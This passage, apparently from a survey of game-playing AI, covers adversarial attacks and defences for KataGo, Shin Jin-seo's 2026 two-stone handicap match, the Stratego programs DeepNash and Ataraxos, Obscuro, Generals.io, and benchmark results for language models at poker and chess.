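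The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. After the final passes, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules that KataGo used have no such step, so a few doomed stones left inside a large territory can keep that territory from counting. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

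The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a real weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the entire ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

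More search helped KataGo, but not enough. In these tests the attacker ran 600 simulations per move:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

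The attacker plays Go so badly that ordinary amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo account run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. The method also worked when KataGo and Leela Zero ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have since used it against several more programs. The attacker had therefore found a general strategy that people could understand and reuse.

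### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

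Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further, along with two others. Against Wu's December 2023 network, a retrained ring attacker won 65% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Another attacker used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations but did worse when KataGo searched more. Wu added both attacks to the training, but the May 2024 network still lost 56% of games to another ring attacker at 65,536 simulations.

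For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. This made attacks harder but did not stop them. KataGo soon beat each attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, but the last attacker beat the last KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train this version of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

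The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group will survive, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the top humans. It won two of three games against professionals, but a ring attacker beat it 78% of the time.

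This result rules out convolution as the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that always plays itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so nobody punishes the mistake. They also found that blocking any one known attack is easy, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. All these attackers also faced programs that had stopped learning. A program that kept learning during the attacks might be harder to beat.

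### Average strength and worst-case strength

As with the poker programs, a good match record is little evidence that a Go program is hard to exploit. Suppose a program wins 99% of its ordinary games but always loses when a certain kind of position appears, which happens in one game out of 100,000. The flaw lowers its average by a thousandth of a percentage point, so no match of realistic length would reveal it, but an opponent who knows how to reach the position would win every time.

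The evidence suggests that these positions hardly ever arise in normal play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. Players reviewing their own games can still trust KataGo's judgement in almost every position. But an opponent can create these positions deliberately, and the method has been public since 2022. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but it may not be the favourite against a strong amateur who knows the method.

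Several generations of KataGo did not learn to avoid this mistake, though human players easily do. The comparison could be called unfair to the machine, since nobody can make a fixed copy of a human champion and practise against it for months. Champions may well have undiscovered weaknesses of their own.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, in a match arranged by a Korean media group ten years after Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Lee and Ke Jie had played AlphaGo on even terms, but Shin said that beating today's programs that way was impossible, according to 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. He expected to be the favourite with three extra stones and thought two would be worth trying, so he took two.

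The 6.5 points that White receives for moving second in Korean even games give a rough value for two stones. If that compensation is fair, the player who moves first on an empty board is 6.5 points ahead, so Black is 6.5 points behind when White moves first. If Black already has one stone on the board and White is to move, Black is 6.5 points ahead, so that stone is worth 13 points. A second stone adds about as much, for a lead of about 19.5 points. Published estimates of Shin's head start were close to this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 put it at 18.5 points in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), and the newspaper 羊城晚报 put it at about 17 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

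Shin had five hours per game and then a single 30-second overtime period. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play every move within 20 seconds, and it could not calculate while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model for home computers, with a total of 96 gigabytes of memory. The second game lasted 290 moves and took about 4 hours 50 minutes. At 20 seconds a move, KataGo used at most 48 minutes, so Shin used at least four hours.

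At the start of each game, the computer estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%. KataGo learns such estimates from games against itself, so the figure is the chance that a second KataGo would win from Shin's position. In the first game, KataGo surprised him with unusual opening moves. His estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70, KataGo was ahead by move 102, and he resigned after 245 moves.

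For the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled nearly a quarter of the board by move 53, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Around move 160 he cut off some white stones in the centre. The cut raised his lead from six points to eight, but his estimated chance of winning slipped from 99% to 98% because the position had become more complicated. It later fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that at one stage he thought he would lose, but he won by 4.5 points. He was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap.

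In the third game he avoided fights, built a large area from the top of the board to the centre, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. He won the match 2–1 and received 250 million won and a car.

Pelrine beat KataGo without a head start years before Shin did, although PC Gamer, in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, calls Shin the first human to defeat it. Shin's match is still much better evidence about the difference in normal strength, because he won with ordinary, careful Go, while Pelrine used a trick.

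A handicap can measure this difference even if the program would win every even game, because the gap is the number of extra stones at which both sides win some games. In Shin's match, it was roughly two stones. His winning margins are consistent with that estimate. He lost about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third, so KataGo gained ground even in the games he won.

The estimate is rough. The winner of a three-game match always wins by at least 2–1, so the score can't show that two stones is exactly the right handicap. 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), cites a Korean newspaper's report that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly at two stones. Time limits also matter. Lee told reporters that he had lost to AI with a two-stone start, and that he barely won when it had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Can't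 stop AI in Go*). With more time or faster hardware, KataGo would probably have been harder to beat.

Humans are therefore still behind, despite Shin's victory. In early 2015 the best programs needed about four extra stones against a top professional. In 2026 the best professional needed about two against a program that had to move quickly, a shift of about six stones in eleven years.

### What AI has done to human Go

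Human players have also improved since 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a Go program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, which tended to be better than earlier novelties. Because a program judged the moves, players could score well by copying AI openings, so some of the gain may be memory rather than understanding.

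The benefit may not have spread evenly. In a lecture the day before Shin's first game, Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the gap between players because the top professionals make better use of it (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026)). Lee was speaking from experience and gave no measurements, but his explanation is plausible because KataGo shows every player the same best move, and stronger players are more likely to work out why it is best.

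## 2022 to 2026: Stratego and chess with hidden pieces

### Why poker's methods did not scale

A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands, so Libratus and DeepStack could consider all of them. Researchers could not extend this approach to games with much more hidden information.

Stratego is the standard example. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag. Bombs can't move but beat every attacker except a Miner, and the Spy can capture the Marshal, the strongest piece, by attacking it. Many of the pieces are identical, including eight Scouts and six Bombs, so the number of different arrangements is

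40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

At one byte per arrangement, a list like the ones DeepStack kept for poker hands would fill more than a billion yottabytes.

A program also has to consider what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Suppose you hold the ace of spades in poker. You know that your opponent doesn't have it, but your opponent can't tell that you do. To predict your bets, your opponent has to imagine how you would play other hands, including some that would make you worry about facing the ace of spades. The program therefore has to include positions in which your opponent holds that ace, even though you know they don't. In heads-up hold'em, repeating this reasoning eventually brings in every combination of two hands, which is 1,326 × 1,225, or about 1.6 million positions, few enough for a computer to store easily.

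In Fog of War chess the chains lead much further, because each player misses most of the other's moves. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after only two moves per side, that look unrelated but are nine steps of "I think that you think" apart. The table compares the amount of hidden information in three games:

| Game | Positions one player cannot tell apart | Positions that cover what the players know about each other's knowledge |
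|---|---|---|
| Heads-up hold'em, before the shared cards | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | Often 1 million, sometimes 1 billion | 10¹⁸ or more |
| Stratego, before the first move | 1.4 × 10³³ | 2 × 10⁶⁶ |

Stratego games are also long, often taking hundreds of moves, and it is hard to tell how much each move contributed to the result (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*).

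### DeepNash

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in Science in December 2022, used a neural network to choose each move directly, without searching ahead or trying to identify the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned entirely from self-play.

DeepNash used Regularised Nash Dynamics to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, as it can in StarCraft. During training, the program lost some of its reward if its strategy strayed from a fixed reference strategy. This penalty made the learning settle on one strategy, which then became the new reference. Repeating this process moved the program towards a Nash equilibrium.

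DeepNash learned to bluff and to sacrifice pieces for information. In one game it chased an enemy Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. Its human opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to ambush it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash gave up a Major and a Colonel but learned where its opponent's Marshal, General and three other strong pieces were. It estimated its chance of winning at 70%, despite having fewer strong pieces, and it won.

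DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against earlier programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against human players on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players of all time. Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego* quotes Karl Tuyls, one of DeepNash's developers, as saying that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it".

DeepNash was an expert Stratego player but not superhuman, and its Gravon ranking made it look stronger than it was. Sokota and colleagues note that most players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and that DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top human level. DeepNash was a rival to their own program, but later results support them. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked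 players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history.

### Obscuro

By contrast, Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program that beat the top-ranked human 16–4 in August 2024, depends almost entirely on search. Zhang and Sandholm made that possible by leaving out most of what older methods would have included.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. That is too many to analyse, so on each turn it picks a few hundred at random and combines them with the tree left over from its previous move.

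Obscuro then discards positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about knowledge. Suppose its queen is on its starting square, but the opponent may think the queen is about to attack. Obscuro has to consider positions with an attacking queen, even though it knows the queen isn't there, because otherwise it couldn't bluff. But it drops a position if it knows the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. In theory a dropped position could still affect the best move, so the method gives up the guarantees some poker programs had, though in practice it usually works well.

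Obscuro solves this reduced game and enlarges it at the same time. One part of the program runs a fast version of CFR, the method behind most poker programs, on the current tree. Two other parts add new positions where play is likely to go under the current strategies. While the program explores alternatives for one player, it has the other follow the current strategy, which avoids spending time on positions that neither player would try to reach. The chess engine Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board.

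When time runs out, Obscuro chooses at random among at most three moves, but only if it calculates that randomizing is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. It scored a surprisingly high 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version that randomized more freely, perhaps because the small probabilities in an approximate solution often belong to bad moves. However, the limit also makes Obscuro more predictable, which may make it easier to exploit, and matches against similar versions of the program would not reveal that.

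Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm had built in 2021. It also won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength, all rated well below the champion. The champion had a night between the two halves of the match to study the first ten games. Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Such short limits favour a machine, but they are normal for this game.

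Stockfish's evaluation function accounts for a good part of Obscuro's strength. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version that only counted pieces and visible squares. That simpler version still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the new search improved play even without Stockfish. But Obscuro needs a good evaluation function from a related game and must hold every possible position in memory. Stratego has no such function and too many possible positions to store.

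### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

Sokota and colleagues, at four American universities, built Ataraxos, a program that combines learning and search to play Stratego. They released a preprint in November 2025, and the paper appeared in Nature on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces, placing them one at a time, and another that moves them. Both started from random play and learned together, because a good arrangement depends on how the pieces will move. After each batch of games, training made successful choices more likely. It also restrained what the networks learned by pulling them back towards random play, which is a form of regularization. The main innovation was to match the size of each training update to the strength of this pull.

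A simplified game shows why the two have to match. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. At equilibrium both choose heads half the time. Let x be the amount by which Ann's probability of heads exceeds one-half, and y the same for Bob. If y is positive, Ann gains by raising x, and if x is positive, Bob gains by lowering y. With updates of size η and a pull of strength α, they learn like this:

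new x = x + η(y − αx)

new y = y − η(x + αy)

Each update multiplies their distance from equilibrium, √(x² + y²), by √((1 − ηα)² + η²). Here are the results for four combinations:

| Pull, α | Update size, η | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Grows by 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks by 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Grows by 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Shrinks by 0.5% |

Without the pull, Ann and Bob chase each other in widening circles. A strong pull lets them take large steps and still approach equilibrium. Random play is the right strategy in this game, but not in most games. A poker player with an unbeatable hand, for example, should not bet it only half the time. The pull therefore has to weaken as training goes on, and the updates have to shrink with it, or Ann and Bob will start circling again.

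Ataraxos began training with a strong pull and large updates, then reduced both over time. The program did not learn to play well if the pull weakened too slowly. If it weakened too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Sokota and colleagues also trained the move network only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than it expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also improved the final result, for reasons they can't yet explain.

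The training took 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash. It used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, plus four more for four days to train a separate network that guesses the opponent's pieces. Sokota and colleagues put the cost below $8,000 at 2025 prices. They estimate, relying partly on one DeepNash developer's memory, that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Both figures cover only the final training, not salaries or earlier experiments.

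### How Ataraxos chooses a move

The additional network, the belief network, learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, in which every piece's identity was known. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb, for instance, and one that ran away from a Captain is probably weaker than a Captain. The program can therefore draw likely arrangements one at a time, without listing them all.

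Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of such arrangements. It tries each candidate move in them, lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 plies, and averages the network's estimates of who will win. In the match against Niemeijer it ran 1,000 of these simulations per move, which took about 1.3 seconds on one chip.

It does not simply play the move with the best average, because an opponent could exploit such a predictable program. Instead, it performs one more update of the kind used in training, but only for the current decision. The new probability of each move is proportional to

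exp[(q + 0.02 ln p + 0.002 ln r) / 0.022]

where q is the estimated result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p is the probability that the move network gave the move, and r is its probability under random play. Suppose the network prefers move A to move B by 60% to 40%, but the simulations give A a value of 0.10 and B a value of 0.12. If r is the same for both, the probability of B rises from 40% to 63%. Without the term for p, it would rise above 99.99%, although the two moves are almost equally good.

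Sokota and colleagues tested the search with and without that term. The move network alone rated 2,095 Elo points, the full search raised this to 2,218, and search without the term lowered it to 1,733. The simulations assume that both sides play like Ataraxos, so a program that relies entirely on them learns to beat a copy of itself and does badly against anyone else. Claudico's search in poker had a similar flaw, which Libratus mostly fixed by limiting what the opponent could gain. Ataraxos instead limits how far a search can move it from a strategy that is already good.

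Most of Ataraxos's strength came from self-play. News coverage gave the belief network most of the credit, and Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) calls it the program's "key advantage", but the tests suggest it played a smaller role. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the network with guesses that assumed the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random, the program's rating fell only from 2,218 to 2,148, and the margins of error nearly account for the difference.

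### The series against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships, and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks in 2025 on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found.

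Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost one and drew four. Ignoring draws, we would expect a result at least that lopsided between equal players about once in 1,900 series. That figure assumes independent games. They weren't quite independent because Niemeijer was learning as he went, but learning should have helped him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, thought playing a fixed strategy was a large handicap for the program. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These results make it superhuman at Stratego.

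Players noticed that Ataraxos played differently from people. It placed strong pieces near the front more often, and it often put its Flag in a back corner, which most people consider hard to defend. It kept its Scouts until late in the game. When losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players consider rude. Its gambles succeeded so often that it seemed lucky.

Ataraxos never played DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos is very probably stronger, since it beat Niemeijer easily and DeepNash lost to him, but nobody can say by how much. Nobody has reported training a program to exploit Ataraxos, though other researchers could try because the code is public. Twenty games against one person are a much weaker test for exploitable weaknesses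 than the attacks on KataGo.

### Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build programs for three other games. In one of them, Barrage Stratego, each side has only eight pieces, so games are shorter and depend more on bluffing and luck. While the belief network was still training, the program played without search in 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked humans. It beat the fourth-ranked player 29–17 with 4 draws, the third-ranked player 36–12 with 2 draws, and the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, 26–21 with 3 draws, though the margin against Niemeijer could easily be luck.

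Niemeijer then played another 50 games against the program with search. By then he knew its style and had seen 50 of its arrangements. The program won 31–14 with 5 draws, a margin that equal players would match or exceed less than 2% of the time. Together, the four matches are good evidence that the program is superhuman.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Ataraxos set new records for programs in games with two, three, four and five players, and reached the maximum score of 25 in 58% to 90% of games, depending on the number of players. All the players in each game were copies of the same program, so, as with self-play in Diplomacy, the result does not show how well it would cooperate with people.

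In dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, two players cooperate against a third. Ataraxos beat each of the two strongest earlier programs over 10,000 deals. Sokota and colleagues did not test it against people in dou dizhu or Hanabi, so there is no evidence that it is superhuman at either game, only that it is better than other programs.

### Generals.io

Another group found in 2026 that even simpler training could produce a superhuman program. In the online game Generals.io, two players expand their territory and try to capture each other's general, a base hidden in fog. Both move every half-second, and a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on four chips for seven days, with no human games or search, and with rewards only for winning or losing. The network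 played only against its current self, whereas OpenAI Five had used older versions of itself and AlphaStar had needed a league of opponents.

At first the program hardly ever found the enemy general, so it had nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues started the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance as the program improved. The program also seems to have learned to guess where the enemy was without a separate belief network. After first contact, but before the general came into view, one part of the network focused on the right region of the map or one next to it 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses.

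The program led the public ranking in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, 189–67. Luck cannot explain that margin, and Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to find a weakness, far more than most human champions have had against a program. The program also beat shimatetsu, who had reached an equally high rating, 32–18. Equal players would produce a margin at least this wide about 6.5% of the time.

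Sokota and colleagues had found that the exact schedule for reducing the pull and the update size was crucial for Ataraxos. Straka and colleagues tried three different schedules, and the resulting programs were about equally strong. They suspect that the starting and final values matter more than the path between them, though they ran each schedule only once.

### How far a fast simulator is enough

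Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now achievable for many strategic problems if people can build a fast, accurate simulator. Both Ataraxos and the Generals.io program depended on one. Ataraxos's simulator updates millions of Stratego positions a second. The Generals.io simulator runs 42.8 million turns a second on a single chip, whereas an older one ran 8,800 on an ordinary processor. Straka and colleagues checked the new simulator's accuracy by replaying 10,000 human games, and every square matched the real game on every turn.

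Speed alone was not enough, however. Ataraxos became much weaker when its developers removed parts of the training method. Under the rules of Strategus, a game is a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but training with a limit of 100 moves produced a stronger program, perhaps because the lower limit discouraged pointless manoeuvres.

A ready-made simulator may also be less necessary than the claim implies. The program in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) learns its own model of a game and uses it to look ahead, much as MuZero did in chess and Go. It won up to 80% of its games against a program trained with DeepNash's method, including in games where the players' shared knowledge leaves more than 10¹⁸ possibilities. Nobody has yet used this approach to beat top humans at a game like Stratego.

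Accuracy is the harder requirement outside games. Stratego's rules describe the game completely, and self-play supplies the opponents. Because the two players' interests are opposed, a strategy close to equilibrium is safe against anyone, so the simulator doesn't have to predict how people behave. Zewe suggests business negotiations as a possible use, but both sides can gain from a negotiated deal. A simulator that left out how real people respond to offers could train a program to make ones that only its own copies would accept.

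## 2025 and 2026: General language models playing games

The programs that beat champions at chess, Go, poker and Stratego were each designed for one game or a few similar ones. General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, learn mainly from text and can also translate, write code and answer questions. Researchers test them at games in three ways: the model chooses every move unaided, plays with the help of written expert advice or a solver, or writes a separate program that plays. In late 2026, unaided models play chess about as well as strong club players and lose to the best poker program. Expert advice roughly halves their poker losses. The StarCraft programs they write in an hour lose nearly every game against the best human-written ones.

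### Poker without help

In March 2026 GTO Wizard let outside researchers test their own programs against its poker program, which had beaten Slumbot by a wide margin. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and gives results for models from several companies. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. It received a text record of the hand so far and replied with an action and an explanation, without a calculator or a solver.

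Over 5,000 hands, luck would typically shift the raw result by about 180 mbb/hand, which is more than the best model's loss. GTO Wizard therefore corrects the scores with AIVAT. For example, if a model bets all 200 of its big blinds with a 70% chance of winning and its opponent calls, it will win 80 big blinds on average. If the last cards make it lose 200 instead, AIVAT adds the difference of 280 back to its score.

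GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 1,362 mbb/hand, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, the best model in the March test, lost 160 mbb/hand (standard error 30). Some of the remaining loss came from misreading the cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were the same suit, and the error usually lasted for the rest of the hand. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three fours but wrote that it held a king and a queen and had missed the board completely.

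GPT-5.3 was also predictable. When it reraised before the shared cards appeared, it nearly always had one of the best starting hands, so an observant opponent could fold. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never took advantage of this. Provost and colleagues point out that their test detects only actions that lose money against a perfect opponent. It misses good actions taken in the wrong proportions, just as choosing each move one-third of the time in rock-paper-scissors wins nothing on average from a player who always chooses rock.

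A small loss in this test can therefore hide a large weakness, but it is also compatible with strong play against people. Strong human players lose to near-equilibrium programs too. The four professionals who played Libratus in 2017 lost 147 mbb/hand, and in a later run of GTO Wizard's test GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb/hand without any help. Losing at this rate doesn't rule out that GPT-5.5 is as good as those professionals, but it doesn't show it either, because the opponents were different. A direct match would settle the question, but neither this test nor the later run included human players. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* reported in June 2026 that the company had tested every major language model and that none had won.

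### Poker with written rules or a solver

The later run was part of *PokerSkill* (May 2026), which tested whether expert advice would help. Before each decision, ordinary code identifies the type of hand, the pattern of the shared cards and the betting so far. It then gives the model only the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand.

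The code also gives each hand a budget for betting and another for calling. A pair that includes the highest shared card, for example, is usually good enough to bet in two rounds or call in three, while a middling pair can call only once or twice. Large bets use up the budget faster. The code removes actions that the hand is too weak to justify, and the model chooses from the rest.

These are the results against GTO Wizard's program, in mbb/hand:

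| Player | Plain instructions | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules with no model | | −132 ± 19 |

Losses fell by 49% to 61%. The improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.6, significance depends on whether the standard error of its result with plain instructions is 44 or 86, the figure Provost and colleagues give.

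GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either GPT-5.5 or the rules alone, so the model's judgement seems to have helped. However, the version without a model always took the first action on the list of permitted ones, and a slightly better way of choosing might have closed part of the gap. The system is described as "solver-free" and doesn't consult a solver during play, but it still depends on solvers indirectly, because the players who wrote the rules had learned from them for years.

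Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, went further and let a model call a solver. They had first tested older models at limit hold'em and Leduc hold'em, where the models often misjudged their hands. GPT-4o, for instance, recommended folding a king and a ten, which had about a 60% chance of winning. Some models also acted against their own reasoning. The small model Qwen2.5-3B raised with a ten and a three after its reasoning had correctly called for a fold.

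Dai and colleagues tried to correct these faults by training the model on about 5,000 examples of a solver's choices, each with a written explanation, and then having it practice with rewards based on CFR's regrets. The model's explanations improved, but it still couldn't play competitively. Their next system, ToolPoker, learned to send each situation to a solver, which returned the recommended action, the hand's chance of winning and the opponent's possible hands. ToolPoker played much better and gave more accurate explanations. Since the solver supplied the actions, this is evidence that a language model can use a solver, but not that it can play well without one.

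### Chess

Language models were poor at chess until recently. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got a rating of only 758 on its low setting. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models, and none could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used 100 new positions so models couldn't rely on remembered games. In December 2025 the best model found the right move in fewer than 40 of them. Epoch AI also gave five human players 20 of the puzzles each, and the best two solved 75%.

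Newer models are much stronger. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, estimates their strength on the scale of the chess site Lichess, using games against other models and against engines of known strength. These are some of its results from mid-November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal moves at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
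| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2,178 | 1,973–2,384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1,587 | 1,416–1,758 | 23 | 98.7% |

The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2,130 on FIDE's scale, the level of a strong club player, but a human of similar strength would hardly ever try an illegal move. If illegal attempts are independent of each other, Gemini 4 Carbon has about an 8% chance of making at least one in 40 moves, GPT-6 Astra 18% and Claude Fable 5.2 52%. A model that tries an illegal move gets one more try and forfeits the game if that is illegal too.

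These ratings are rough because the models have played few games and because another study rated one of them very differently. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) also used the Lichess scale and had each model play 32 games against engines. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201, close to its leaderboard rating, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating. Differences in instructions, opponents or the handling of illegal moves might explain the gap.

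Both sets of ratings are well below the median Lichess rating of grandmasters at fast chess, which Bhaskar and colleagues give as 2,730. They also counted mistakes, meaning moves that reduce a player's expected chance of winning by 10% or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes in 11% of positions from ordinary human games, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13%. At those rates, a model would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game.

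Dedicated engines are stronger still. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3,653 on a list of computer players. That list uses a different scale from Lichess, but the difference in scales is far too small to explain a gap of about 1,400 points.

QUEEN, a program by Bhaskar and colleagues, came close to grandmaster level. It connects a small general language model to the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, so the language model can use what the network has learned about a position. QUEEN first learned to answer simple questions, such as which pieces could give check. It then improved through a process resembling AlphaGo Zero's training. QUEEN explained a position, suggested three moves, and explained the position after each of them. Another language model combined these into a better explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained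 on the result. Stockfish filtered out explanations that recommended worse moves.

Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697. An early version without the Leela network was rated only 514. Much of the skill therefore came from that network, which already played chess extremely well. QUEEN's explanations were less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, partly because they sometimes described patterns that weren't on the board. It gave its own explanations 3.61, though a model may not be a fair judge of its own work.

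### Writing a program that plays

A language model that plays badly might still write a program that plays well. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with the original StarCraft, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. Each model had one hour to write a bot in C++. It started with ready-made tools for simulating battles and analysing maps, the code of three simple demonstration bots, and a starter bot that could only gather resources. It could play practice games and read reports on them, but had no internet access.

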